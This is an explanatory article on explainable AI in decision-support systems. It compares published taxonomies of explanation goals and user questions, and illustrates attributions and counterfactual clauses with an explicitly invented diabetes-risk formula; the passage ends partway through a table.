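# Explanation goals in decision-support systems and the XAI elements and visualisations that serve them

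## What explanations are for in decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. For example, a doctor may read a program's estimate of a patient's risk of heart disease before choosing a treatment, and a loan officer may read a credit score before approving a loan. Many of these systems now use machine learning, which builds a model from patterns in past cases. A model is the formula or program that turns the facts of a case into an output, and it can be too complicated for anyone to follow. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to help people understand how an AI model reaches its outputs.

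People wanted such information before machine learning existed. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2017) reviews 217 studies of advice-giving systems, a term that covers decision-support systems, expert systems and other knowledge-based programs, and the recommender systems that online shops use. Expert systems were advising doctors decades ago, and their designers already relied on explanations to win users' trust. These explanations were often little more than logs of the rules the system had applied. Non-experts found the logs hard to understand, so in many cases only developers used them, for debugging.

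### Support and automation

Decision-support systems differ in how much of the decision they automate. Nunes and Jannach put recommender systems, which help a user choose, towards one end of the range and automated pricing algorithms, which set prices on their own, at the other. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) divides the range into assistance, augmentation, and full or partial automation. In assistance, a model summarises information or forecasts a quantity, and a person uses the result to understand the problem and decide. For example, a doctor reads a risk score before deciding. In augmentation, people keep the task because automating it is undesirable or infeasible, and the software supports their thinking. Full or partial automation suits settings regular enough for a machine to handle.

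In American medicine the boundary has legal consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes which programs for health professionals fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Two of its four criteria concern the clinician's role. The software may inform or influence her decision but may not replace or direct her judgment. It must also let her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

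Oversight depends partly on how much time a clinician has. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the program meets the other criteria. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it stays under device oversight, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. The rule addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system, which can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because no alert prompted them.

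A system with a person in the loop can still automate decisions rather than support them. If a doctor signs off every output because she has no means of judging it, the software in practice makes the decision. To make review possible, the FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language which inputs the software needs, how it works in general, what data and validation studies support it, and which of the patient's values are missing or unexpected. Whether this information helps people catch more bad advice has to be tested in experiments.

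### An invented diabetes-risk tool

Most of the vocabulary is easier to learn from an example. The tool below and its numbers are invented, so it is not suitable for judging a real person's health. It estimates the probability of diabetes from blood glucose (in millimoles per litre), body mass index (BMI), weekly hours of exercise, and age.

score = −1.5 + 0.8 × (glucose − 5.5) + 0.1 × (BMI − 27) − 0.3 × (weekly exercise hours − 3) + 0.03 × (age − 50)

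probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each of the four facts is a feature, a piece of information that describes the input. The features of a house might be its size, location and age, and those of a photograph might be single pixels or whole objects. The subtracted numbers are the population averages, so each bracket is the difference between this person's value and the average. The multipliers in front of the brackets are weights. The minus sign before 0.3 means more exercise lowers the score.

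The score is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of diabetes divided by the probability of no diabetes. A score of 0 means even odds, or a 50% probability. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the resulting increase in probability depends on the starting probability. One point raises a probability of 18% to 38%, but raises one of 95% only to 98%.

A person with average values on all four features has a score of −1.5 and a probability of 18%. The patient who serves as the running example has a glucose level of 6.5 and a BMI of 33, exercises for 1 hour a week and is 60 years old. Her score is 0.8, which gives a risk of 69%. (Dividing that score among the four features already produces one kind of explanation, a feature attribution.)

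The tool predicts a risk of 69%. It also flags anyone at or above a threshold of 50% as high risk, so two people at 49% and 51% get different labels for almost the same risk. A question about the label can need a different answer from a question about the percentage. "What would remove the flag?" is about getting from 69% to below 50%, while "Why is my risk so high?" is more naturally about how 69% compares with the average person's 18%.

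A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as this patient's 69%, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. For a tool this simple, the formula can serve as a global explanation. Supporting information can also be local, such as the model's certainty about one case, or global, such as its accuracy over many cases. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) links local explanations to verification, since the reasons behind a specific decision help a user check it. Over time, users can also develop a general understanding of how the system operates through experience with its computations.

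Few systems in use are as easy to read as the diabetes tool, whose explanations anyone can check against the formula by hand. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish two ways to provide an explanation. A developer can choose a model that people can interpret directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, or choose an opaque one, such as a neural network, and apply a separate technique afterwards to explain its outputs. Most of these separate techniques approximate the model, so their explanations can misrepresent what it computes.

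A faithful explanation of the formula describes only how the tool calculates its result. If the patient enters four hours of exercise instead of one, the tool will certainly return a lower number. The formula's weights don't prove that her actual risk would fall by the same amount, because that depends on physiology.

### Why the person who decides asks

People do not want every prediction explained. *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people usually want an explanation when something differs from what they expected. They may also want one when watching for an event that is expected but important or costly.

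Interviews by Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, fit this account. They interviewed 32 members of the public, none with technical knowledge of AI, about four tasks: pricing a house, checking one's diabetes risk, buying a self-driving car and studying birds for an exam. The researchers chose tasks in which the stakes and liability ruled out leaving the decision entirely to the AI. When the AI's prediction clashed with their own, most participants wanted to know why, though some lost trust and did not want to look further. Demand for explanations was weaker when the prediction matched participants' expectations, and one participant would "not even waste my time" on an explanation.

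Interview participants wanted explanations for two broad reasons. The more basic one was to verify the prediction. The other was to learn from the system or improve their own outcome, which tended to matter once they had developed trust. One participant in the diabetes task expected to lose interest in the reasons for the result at that point and to want to know how to reduce the risk.

The two motives can call for different explanations of the same prediction. Jin and colleagues describe a house seller and an estate agent who use the same pricing tool. Suppose it values a house at $650,000. The seller wants to raise the price, so she needs to know which changes within her budget would increase the estimate. The agent would have valued the house at $700,000 and wants to know why the tool's estimate is lower.

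A chart showing that floor area and location drove the estimate helps the agent, who can compare it with her own reasoning and may notice that the tool has no record of the new roof. It does little for the seller, who can't change either factor. One of the interviewees, shown how floor area and number of rooms affect prices, reported only "the feeling of disappointment" for this reason. Advice that a new kitchen would add $15,000 gives the seller something to act on, but it leaves the agent with a $50,000 gap to explain.

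Job titles are a poor guide to these differences because one person's goal changes with the occasion. Liao and Varshney describe a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when she starts using it (a global explanation) and later wants its reasoning about a particular patient (a local one). They conclude that a good explanation depends on what the recipient already knows and what she wants it for, so revealing everything about a model may only overwhelm her.

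Psychologists have found the same dependence outside computing. In two studies, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo showed that people's current goals affect how they rate explanations. They rate an explanation higher when it uses the kind of relationship that will help with the judgments they expect to make next. These ratings do not show whether the preferred explanations led to better judgments. The philosopher David Danks and a co-author argue similarly that a system has no single "intelligibility", only different types for different people and uses.

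Both the decision-maker and the people affected by a decision can have a claim to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the organisation using the system when certain high-risk AI systems are behind a decision that significantly affects them. An applicant who is refused a loan will probably want a different explanation than the loan officer does, even though both are asking about the same output.

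### From goal to test

If the right explanation depends on the goal, a designer has to start with the goal. In Wang and colleagues' method, the designer first finds out what users are trying to reason about and where their reasoning is likely to go wrong, then picks explanations that suit those needs, and finally builds them into an interface. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by the same team, connects goals to the plain questions that users ask a system, such as "why?" and "what if?".

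Together, the two papers supply the first four of five steps. The first is the explanation goal, which is what the user wants to know or be able to do. The goal leads to a question. The answer consists of XAI elements, the basic pieces of information in an explanation, such as a feature's value or a whole example case. A visualisation or a piece of text then presents these elements to the user. The fifth step is to test whether the user can now do what she set out to do. For the two users of the house-pricing tool, the steps might be as follows.

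| Link | House seller | Estate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the price | Find out why the tool disagrees with her |
| Question | How could the estimate be higher? | Why not my price? |
| Element | The features to change, with their new values | The contribution of each feature to the estimate |
| Visualisation | The house before and after, with the differences highlighted | A bar chart, largest contribution first |
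| Test | Picks the renovation that raises the estimate most | Names the feature or missing fact behind the gap |

Keeping the links separate helps to locate a failure. Jin and colleagues showed participants a heatmap of how two features jointly affect a prediction. This information is relevant to anyone who wants to change an outcome, but only a few participants could read the heatmap correctly, so the failure was in the visualisation. If the house seller were given a clear bar chart of contributions, the failure would come earlier in the chain, because she did not ask about contributions.

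Testing whether explanations serve their goals is the step most often missing. Wang and colleagues derived their framework from existing literature and applied it by building a diagnostic aid for intensive care. Fourteen clinicians used the aid on one or two patient cases each while thinking aloud. The sessions showed how clinicians used the explanations, but did not measure whether their diagnoses improved. Jin and colleagues object that the links Lim and colleagues drew between goals and questions are mainly conceptual and lack evidence from users.

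Their own evidence is different, but it does not test performance either. Participants picked and combined paper cards, each showing one form of explanation, and in 231 of 279 responses (83%) they judged that their combination met the goal at hand. This measures what participants believed the explanations had done for them, and some had misread the cards. Several took the features with the largest attributions to be causes they could act on. One saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in the diabetes prediction, so she planned to change her diet and not bother going to the gym every day.

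## How explanation goals have been classified

Researchers have drawn up several lists of explanation goals. The lists overlap, but some use the same word for different goals, and they differ in whose goals they include. Some of the material comes from psychologists, who studied why people explain things to each other long before computers were expected to provide explanations.

### From psychology to three goals

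The psychologist Fritz Heider, who studied how people account for each other's behaviour, held that people look for explanations to build a stable model of someone or something, which they use for prediction and control. An employee who works out that her manager is irritable before deadlines can predict the bad days and ask for leave on a better one.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews this and other research for AI researchers. He concludes that the primary function of explanation is to help people learn, because learning gives them better models that they can use to their advantage. This would explain why people ask questions about surprises, which their existing models handled badly. Miller also reports work by Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo showing that people may understand something better after trying to explain it, even if they do not reach the correct explanation.

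Wang and colleagues applied this account to XAI design. They summarise Miller as saying that people learn by filtering a situation down to a small set of causes, and by generalising from what they observe to a conceptual model that lets them predict and control what happens next. This gives two goals, with prediction and control as the benefit of the second. Lim and colleagues made prediction and control a separate goal, giving three in total: filter causes, generalise and learn, and predict and control.

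The diabetes tool shows how the three differ. The patient with the 69% risk filters causes when she finds that her glucose level adds 0.8 points to her score, more than any other feature, while her age adds only 0.3. She generalises when she realises that each extra hour of weekly exercise takes 0.3 points off anybody's score. She predicts when she can say in advance that exercising for four hours a week instead of one would lower her score from 0.8 to −0.1. She controls the outcome if she then exercises for four hours, which lowers her probability to about 48% and removes the high-risk flag.

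It helps designers to keep these goals separate, because a person can reach one without the others. A patient may know that high-risk patients tend to have high glucose and exercise little, yet have no idea what would remove her own high-risk flag. If she is told only to exercise four hours a week, she can remove the flag without understanding anything about the tool. The meaning of "control" has also shifted, from control over people and events in Heider's work to control over the system's outputs in the work of Lim and colleagues.

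Both papers add a second list from Nunes and Jannach's review of advice-giving systems. Its four goals are transparency (seeing some of the system's inner state or workings), better decisions, debugging (finding and correcting a fault) and moderating trust to an appropriate level. Lim and colleagues then recommend explanations only for the three psychological goals. The second list mostly describes how people use the knowledge in the first. For example, a developer debugs by finding causes, and a doctor who can predict where a tool will go wrong can better decide when to overrule it.

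The goals in both lists have little to do with other people, although psychologists have long seen explanation as social. Miller reports the psychologist Bertram Malle's view that people ask for explanations both to resolve inconsistencies in what they know and to manage social interaction, which includes creating a shared understanding and influencing what others believe or do. A doctor who wants an explanation to show her patient has a social goal of this kind.

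### Lists drawn from systems and their users

Information-systems researchers had asked similar questions about expert systems and other knowledge-based programs. According to Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat's 1999 review, *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, users turn to explanations when an output looks anomalous, when they lack knowledge they need to help solve the problem, or when they want to learn for the longer term. Gregor and Benbasat treat trust and acceptance as effects of good explanations. In a later study by Gregor, which Nunes and Jannach include in their review, people consulted explanations more often, and found them more helpful, when they had to solve a problem together with the system.

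Nunes and Jannach wanted to know what the builders of advice-giving systems had intended their explanations to do. Most of the studies did not state a purpose outright, so the reviewers searched each one for sentences that hinted at it. They found no such sentence in 21 of 190 studies. Across the rest they identified nine purposes:

- transparency
- effectiveness (helping users make good decisions)
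- trust
- persuasiveness
- satisfaction
- education
- scrutability (letting users tell the system that it is wrong)
- efficiency (helping users decide faster)
- debugging

Transparency was the most common, followed by effectiveness.

Nunes and Jannach object to a flat list like this because it suggests that the purposes are independent, when some of them serve others. They propose three levels instead. The top level holds stakeholder goals: getting users to accept a suggestion, getting them to use the system, educating them and improving their decisions. The middle level holds qualities that users perceive in the system, such as trust, usefulness and ease of use. The bottom level holds the four purposes that belong to the explanation itself: transparency, effectiveness, efficiency and persuasiveness.

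A designer starts at the top level and works down. For example, a company that wants long-term customers might decide that users need to feel confident about their choices, and so provide explanations that help them judge whether a suggestion suits them. The connections between levels are still hypotheses, and Nunes and Jannach call for systematic studies of them. Their scheme does make it easier to see that some purposes compete, since an explanation that persuades someone to watch a film may not help her work out whether she would like it.

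In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) start from the user, because they hold that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on the user's needs and goals. They list ten questions that can prompt a user to look for an explanation and pair each with a goal. For example, they pair "How do I use it?" with achieving the main task, "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" with avoiding mistakes, and "Why didn't it do z?" with satisfying curiosity about one decision.

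They define several of their goals as feelings. In their view, someone who asks "How does it work?" wants to feel satisfied at having understood the system. This is a risky way to define a goal, because people can feel that they understand a system when they do not. The patient who believes she understands the diabetes tool would meet the goal even if she then predicted its outputs wrongly.

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) sorts eight goals by the user's expertise. AI novices, who use AI products in daily life, want algorithmic transparency, well-founded trust, protection from bias, and awareness of what happens to their private data. Data experts, who include data scientists and specialists in other fields, want to inspect models and to tune or choose between them. AI experts, who build the models, want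 to interpret and debug them.

People who use decision-support systems at work fit this scheme badly. A clinician who reads a risk score is a specialist who uses machine learning to make decisions, so she should count as a data expert, with the goals of inspecting and tuning models. Yet Mohseni and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support as an example of trust in critical decisions, and list it under the goals of novices. They do say that the grouping is mainly for organisational convenience and that different groups can share a goal.

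Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, compiled the longest list. From more than 100 publications they collected 29 "desiderata", their word for the interests, expectations and demands that people have regarding a system. They distinguish five classes of stakeholder and discuss two important desiderata for each:

- Users want usability and trust.
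- Developers want to verify that the system works as intended, and to improve its performance.
- Affected parties, such as loan applicants, want fairness and ethical treatment.
- Deployers, such as a hospital manager who brings in a diagnostic system, want people to accept it and want it to comply with the law.
- Regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable for mistakes.

Many of these desiderata concern the system itself, and an explanation can't satisfy them all. Langer and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. A desire for fairness, for example, is satisfied substantially if the system is fair, and epistemically if the person can assess how fair it is. Explanations can help satisfy every desideratum epistemically, but they only sometimes help satisfy one substantially. A doctor who understands a recommendation can decide more independently,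 so the explanation gives her some of the autonomy she wants. If an explanation reveals discrimination, however, the system remains unfair until someone fixes it.

This distinction turns a vague wish into a usable explanation goal. Fairness is a property of a loan system, but an explanation might enable someone to judge whether the system treats older applicants worse. Langer and colleagues add that some wishes may not deserve to be satisfied. A job applicant may want to know why she scored badly on a selection test, but the explanation could help later applicants game the test.

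Jin and colleagues gathered eleven goals from earlier papers to use in their interviews. Two of these are situations, in which the prediction either surprises the user or matches her expectations. The other nine are things users may want to do: calibrate their trust, ensure safety, detect bias, tell similar cases apart, learn from the AI, improve the predicted outcome, communicate with other people involved, write a report, or weigh competing objectives that the AI leaves out. In the diabetes task, for example, participants had to consider that an insurer might use the prediction to set their premiums.

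Most of the eleven goals fit under the two motives suggested by the interviews, verification and personal improvement. Calibrating trust and detecting bias are forms of verification, and learning is a form of improvement. Communicating with other people and writing reports don't fit well under either, which suggests that the two motives leave out the social side of explanation that Malle described.

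### The lists side by side

The table sorts the entries of each list under five broad goals. Some entries could go in more than one column, so their placement is partly a matter of judgment.

| List | Finding causes or faults | Learning | Predicting or changing outcomes | Deciding well | Trust | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Filter causes; debug | Generalise and learn | Predict and control | Improve decisions | Moderate trust | Fairness; communicating with others |
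| Nunes and Jannach | Transparency; scrutability | Education | None | Effectiveness; efficiency | Trust; confidence | Predicting the system; fairness |
| Hoffman and colleagues | "What did it just do?"; "Why didn't it do z?" | "How does it work?" | "What will it do next?" | Achieve the task; avoid mistakes | Feeling of trust | Improving one's own outcome; fairness |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Inspect and debug models; reduce bias | Interpret models | None | None | Trust and reliance | Better decisions; improving one's own outcome |
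| Langer and colleagues | Verification; debugging | Education; scientific insight | Human control of the system | Effectiveness; performance | Calibrated trust | Improving one's own outcome |
| Jin and colleagues | Unexpected prediction; detect bias | Learn from the AI | Improve the predicted outcome | Ensure safety; weigh objectives | Calibrate trust | Predicting the system; debugging; speed |

Prediction and control, the goal that Heider put at the centre, has the weakest coverage. It is missing from two of the lists, and Langer and colleagues include only the wish to keep humans in control of the system. A likely reason is that reviewers collected the goals from technical papers, which describe what system builders hoped to achieve and are seldom written by people affected by the decisions, such as a loan applicant who wants a different result next time.

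Classifications can also use the same label for different goals. By "education", Nunes and Jannach mean giving users the knowledge to make decisions in the subject that the system covers, such as diabetes. Langer and colleagues mean learning how to use the system and getting to know its peculiarities. A patient could achieve either without the other, so a designer who promised "education" would have to specify which. Classifications can also differ in whether they treat an item as a goal or as a measure. Mohseni and colleagues, for example, leave decision quality out of their goals but include the joint performance of human and AI among their measures for evaluating explanations.

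### Whose goal is trust?

Trust appears in every row of the table, but its meaning varies. Nunes and Jannach, whose review lists nine purposes, define it as increasing users' confidence in the system. Wang and colleagues adopted this goal from them but specified that the aim is to moderate trust to an appropriate level.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose the diabetes tool overestimates the risk of muscular patients, who have a high BMI but little fat. An explanation that made such a patient more confident in her 69% risk estimate would increase her trust. One that showed her how BMI contributed to the estimate would give her a reason to doubt it, and that doubt would be appropriate.

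Increasing trust regardless of whether the system deserves it is mainly a goal for the provider. Nunes and Jannach point out that it is usually a step towards another goal, which may be to keep people using the system. Miller likewise notes that the explainer may want to generate trust while the person receiving the explanation wants to understand a decision. He accepts that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better "if we want them to act in some positive way". The word "we" is a problem here, because a user who receives the more convincing explanation can't tell whether the action would be good for her or for the provider.

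Langer and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing trust, in the sense of calibrated trust, which is a desideratum of users, from acceptance, which is a desideratum of deployers. Deployers can have good reasons to want acceptance. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system that works well and the doctors ignore it, patients lose out too. But acceptance is worth having only if the system works, and an explanation designed to increase acceptance may also increase it for a bad system.

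Users want to know when to follow a system's advice and when not to, so trust is a poor description of their goal. Their trust is well placed once they know this. Hoffman and colleagues come close to this view when they pair the feeling of trust with the question "What will it do next?" and base trust on being able to observe and predict the system. If researchers only ask whether users trust a system more after an explanation, they measure what the provider wants. To measure what users want, they have to include cases in which the system is wrong.

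### Roles and moments

Mohseni et al. and Langer et al. associate explanation goals with kinds of people. Jin et al. instead define a goal as whatever leads someone to check an explanation at a particular moment, and they stress that it can change even for the same user doing the same task.

Neither side has strong evidence. Where the publications did not indicate who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a class themselves, mostly by common sense, and they note that most of their sources only assert that explanations help. Jin and colleagues took their goals from earlier papers and wrote them into the interview tasks before any participant saw them. Their interviews show that people respond differently to such moments, but the researchers chose the moments themselves.

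The two views are compatible if a person's role limits what they can do with an answer and the moment determines which goal they pursue within those limits. A patient can exercise more and her doctor can order another test, while a regulator can do neither but may be able to take the tool off the market. The patient may first want to check that the tool has her correct glucose level, and a minute later want to know how to lower her risk. She is also both a user and an affected party, an overlap that Langer and colleagues allow for, so a designer could not tell from her role alone which explanation to show first.

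### Is transparency a goal?

Mohseni and colleagues describe helping users understand how a system works as an immediate goal of XAI, and transparency was the most common purpose in Nunes and Jannach's review. It is still an odd goal to list, because transparency is a property of the system, while deciding better and learning are things a person does. If a hospital displayed the formula behind its diabetes tool, the tool would be completely transparent, but a patient who had never heard of log-odds would know no more than before.

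Many designers treat transparency as a means to another goal. In some of the studies Nunes and Jannach reviewed, researchers expected it to produce trust. Langer and colleagues argue more generally that explanations satisfy any desideratum through understanding, which should not count as one outcome among many, although their list of desiderata still includes "have transparent systems". Nunes and Jannach also separate transparency from perceived transparency, because users may believe that an explanation shows how the system works when it does not.

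Two reasons for keeping transparency on the list can be restated as more exact goals, which give a designer a better idea of what to show. One study in the review argued that the human user should be able to explain a decision because she bears the ultimate responsibility for acting. Her goal is to justify the decision. An auditor may want to see everything because she doesn't yet know which fault she is looking for, but her goal is to find faults. The exception is people who are simply curious about how a system works. Their goal is a general understanding, even if "transparency" is a vague name for it.

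### Judging an explanation by its purpose

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues on philosophical grounds for stating the goal first. He observes that researchers disagree about what to explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder), how (the instrument) and why (the goal). He then applies means-end epistemology, which holds that it is rational to adopt different means for different epistemic ends, the things a person wants to know or understand. XAI methods are the means, so a method's suitability depends on the topic, the stakeholder and the goal together, and no method is suitable in general.

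Love, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to decision-support systems in the construction industry. They conclude that nobody can determine whether an explanation is suitable until the stakeholder's goal is specified in detail, and that the goal should be specified before anyone gathers evidence or builds the system.

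A hypothetical example from Love and colleagues shows why an explanation's goal matters. A system predicts an 82% risk of project delay and lists five factors behind the prediction, including an unreliable subcontractor, a late design and a forecast of heavy rain. The list suits a manager who wants to know why the risk is high. Love and colleagues suggest that she might respond by reassessing the subcontractor or speeding up approval of the design. The list is less suitable for choosing between those steps because it doesn't show how much either would lower the risk.

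In the other example, a site supervisor sees a 72% likelihood of a serious incident. The explanation is that the risk would fall to 28% if the share of inexperienced workers dropped from 40% to below 20% and scaffolding inspections went from weekly to twice weekly. The supervisor learns what to change, but not everything that made the site dangerous. Which of the two explanations is better depends on what the person on the site needs to know.

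The means-end argument requires designers to name an end, but it does not help them choose between the user's ends and the provider's. It does at least count against pure persuasion, because it is restricted to epistemic ends, and a user who accepts advice without learning anything has not reached one. The argument also works only if the end is precise. Almost any explanation would serve the goal of "understanding the diabetes tool". By contrast, "finding the smallest increase in exercise that removes the flag" has a correct answer, just over 2 hours 40 minutes a week for the patient with the 69% risk, so a designer can check whether an explanation helps people find it.

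## The questions users ask and the elements that answer them

Once a designer knows a user's goal, she has to work out what the user will ask and what information would answer it. Brian Lim and Anind Dey surveyed people's questions about context-aware applications and compiled a list of them, which they called intelligibility queries. Context-aware applications sense a person's surroundings and adapt to them, for example by silencing a phone in a library.

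### Eight plain questions

Lim and Dey (2011), in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, built the queries into Laksa, a prototype that lets a person's contacts see whether she is available. It infers this from her location, her movement, the sound around her, her ringer setting, her calendar and who is asking. Users pick a question from a menu, and Laksa displays the answer.

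In 2019, Lim and colleagues adapted the list to machine learning in general. The table shows their eight queries, with answers the invented diabetes tool could give the patient with a 69% risk.

| Query | The user's question | Answer for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What facts went into this? | Glucose 6.5, BMI 33, 1 hour of exercise a week, age 60 |
| Outputs | What is the result, and what else could it have been? | 69% and a high-risk flag; the alternative was no flag |
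| Certainty | How sure is the result? | A probability of 69% lies behind the flag |
| Why | Why this result? | Glucose raised her score most |
| Why not | Why not the result I expected? | All four features push her score up, to 0.8 points above the cut-off |
| How to | What would produce the other result? | More than 3 hours 40 minutes of exercise a week |
| What if | What if this fact were different? | With a glucose level of 6.0, her risk would be 60% |
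| When | In what kind of case does this result occur? | The full record of a typical patient with the flag |

An inputs answer lists the facts of the case. Lim and colleagues note that people who ask "why?" may want only these facts. For example, a patient who sees that the tool has somebody else's glucose level needs no further explanation. An outputs answer gives the result and the other possible results. Laksa had separate questions for inputs and outputs, as well as a "description" query for the meaning of its terms.

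Certainty can refer to three probabilities. The prior probability is the share of the whole population with diabetes. A conditional probability uses some of the facts about the patient, such as the risk among everyone aged 60. The posterior probability uses all the available facts, which gives the 69%. Lim and colleagues recommend supporting all three, because users may reason with any of them. To judge how far off the 69% could be, a user needs something else, such as a range, which the tool's formula does not provide.

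A "why" answer shows the inputs that mattered most, either as feature attributions or as the rule that the system applied. Users get a "what if" answer by changing an input and looking at the new result. Lim and Dey offered "what if" queries only for a person's overall availability. They left them out for sound because adjusting the frequencies in background noise is of little use to users.

Lim and colleagues added the when query in 2019. It asks in which circumstances or cases a particular result would occur, and the answer consists of whole cases. It resembles what if, except that the system supplies the case instead of the user. (Lim had earlier used the same word for a question about the time at which a system made an inference.)

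People with the same goal may ask different questions. In later studies, Lim and Dey found that users who wanted to know how an application would behave in a new situation could either ask "what if" or act out the situation and then ask "why". A designer who supports only one question for each goal may therefore omit the one some users would have chosen.

### When "why not" is really "how to"

A why not question contrasts the result the system gave, called the fact, with the result the user expected or wanted, called the foil. In a how to question, the user asks what would bring about the foil. Lim and colleagues argue that a why not answer is essentially a how to answer, because the few inputs that separate the fact from the foil are also the ones to change.

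This is true of some "why not" answers, but two examples from Laksa suggest that it depends on what they contain. Suppose a user asks why the application did not infer that she was cycling. The answer is that her phone is tilted beyond a certain angle and her movement is below a certain intensity. She can infer from these thresholds what would count as cycling.

Suppose a user asks why an application did not classify a sound as talking. A bar chart shows that most features, including the volume and the periods of silence, counted towards music, and only the fluctuation in pitch counted towards talking. The user can see which features led to the result, but not how much quieter the sound would have had to be to be classified as talking.

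Laksa's answers about motion and sound differ because it recognises motion with a decision tree, which consists of thresholds, and sound with a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature. Lim and colleagues accept that "why not" explanations made of attributions are not particularly useful for "how to" questions.

"Why" and "why not" questions can also have the same answer. The diabetes flag is either on or off, so the reasons it is on are the reasons it is not off. With three or more possible results, the answers can differ, because the features that distinguish sitting from walking may not distinguish sitting from standing.

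### Five elements and five structures

Wang and colleagues break the answers down further, into five XAI elements:

- A name identifies an input or output, such as "weekly exercise".
- A value is what the input or output amounts to, such as "1 hour".
- An attribution indicates how important an input was, or whether it pushed the output up or down, such as "+0.6".
- A clause says that a value lies above or below a threshold, such as "exercise above 3.7 hours".
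- An instance is a whole case, such as a past patient with all her values and her result.

Several structures can hold these elements. The simplest is a list, such as attributions sorted by size. A rule joins clauses, as in "if glucose is at least 6.5, BMI is at least 33, weekly exercise is at most 1 hour and age is at least 34, the tool raises the flag". A tree arranges clauses as branches, so each patient follows one path to a result.

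A graph consists of nodes joined by edges and suits relationships between concepts, such as exercise affecting weight and weight affecting glucose. The diabetes formula contains no such links, so a designer would have to take them from medical knowledge. The last structure, the object, is a catch-all for anything from a linear equation to the full record of a past patient.

### The elements for one patient

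The tool already has the feature names and values for the patient with the 69% risk, but it must calculate her attributions. A common method is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the four features, and the payoff is the 2.3-point difference between her score of 0.8 and the average person's score of −1.5.

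To divide it, start with the average person and replace her facts with the patient's, one at a time. Each replacement changes the score by some amount, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change that it makes over all possible orders of replacement. In a linear formula with independent features the order makes no difference, so the calculation reduces to a single step:

attribution = weight × (value − average)

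| Feature | Weight | Value − average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.8 | 6.5 − 5.5 = 1 | +0.8 |
| BMI | 0.1 | 33 − 27 = 6 | +0.6 |
| Exercise | −0.3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | +0.6 |
| Age | 0.03 | 60 − 50 = 10 | +0.3 |

The four attributions add up to 2.3, which lifts the score from −1.5 to 0.8. Exercise has a positive attribution although its weight is negative, because the patient exercises less than average.

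A clause requires a different calculation. Hold her glucose, BMI and age fixed, and the score without the exercise term is −1.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2. The flag disappears when the probability drops below 50%, which means a score below 0:

0.2 − 0.3 × (hours − 3) < 0, so hours > 3.67

She would need more than about 3 hours 40 minutes a week. The same method gives three more clauses, each sufficient on its own: glucose below 5.5, BMI below 25, or age below about 33. The age clause is correct, but a 60-year-old can't act on it.

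The attributions alone would have misled her about what to do. Exercising for 3 hours a week, the average, would reduce her attribution for exercise from +0.6 to zero, but her score would be 0.2 and her risk 55%, so she would keep the flag she might have expected to lose. BMI and exercise also have the same attribution, yet removing the flag takes either lowering her BMI by 8 points or doing 2 hours 40 minutes of extra exercise, and the attributions don't show which is easier.

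An instance adds information that neither attributions nor clauses contain. Suppose the records include a 58-year-old woman with a glucose level of 6.4 and a BMI of 32 who exercised for 4 hours a week. Her score is −0.34 and her risk 42%, so the system did not flag her. The patient can see that a real person had all these values, whereas the clause about exercise assumes that the patient's own BMI and glucose would stay the same.

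The record may also include what happened to this woman later. If she developed diabetes two years later, the patient has a reason to doubt that she herself would be safe if she lost the flag. One case is weak evidence, but it provides information that can't be calculated from the formula.

### Same information, different form

Wang and colleagues identified the elements so that designers could check whether an explanation covers the information users need. Designers can also use them to see when two explanations present the same content in different forms. A bar chart of the patient's four attributions and a sentence listing them contain the same elements, so a user who wants to know how to remove the flag gains nothing from having both. Conversely, a list of her values and a list of her attributions look alike on a screen but answer different questions.

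In a linear model, some elements can be derived from others. Someone who knows the patient's exercise attribution (0.6) and how far her value is from the average (−2) can divide the first by the second to get the weight, −0.3. With the weight and the total score, they can then work out the clause. Few patients would do this, and it would not work in a nonlinear model, because an attribution for one case does not determine how the output changes elsewhere.

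The elements can also be used to compare lists of explanation types. The EUCA framework by Jin and colleagues has twelve types, called explanatory forms. The researchers collected forms from the technical literature and kept those that a person could understand without knowing anything about AI. The right-hand column below breaks down each form using Wang and colleagues' definitions.

| Explanatory form | What it presents | Elements |
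|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The importance of each feature | Names and attributions |
| Feature shape | How the prediction varies with one feature | Name, values and attributions |
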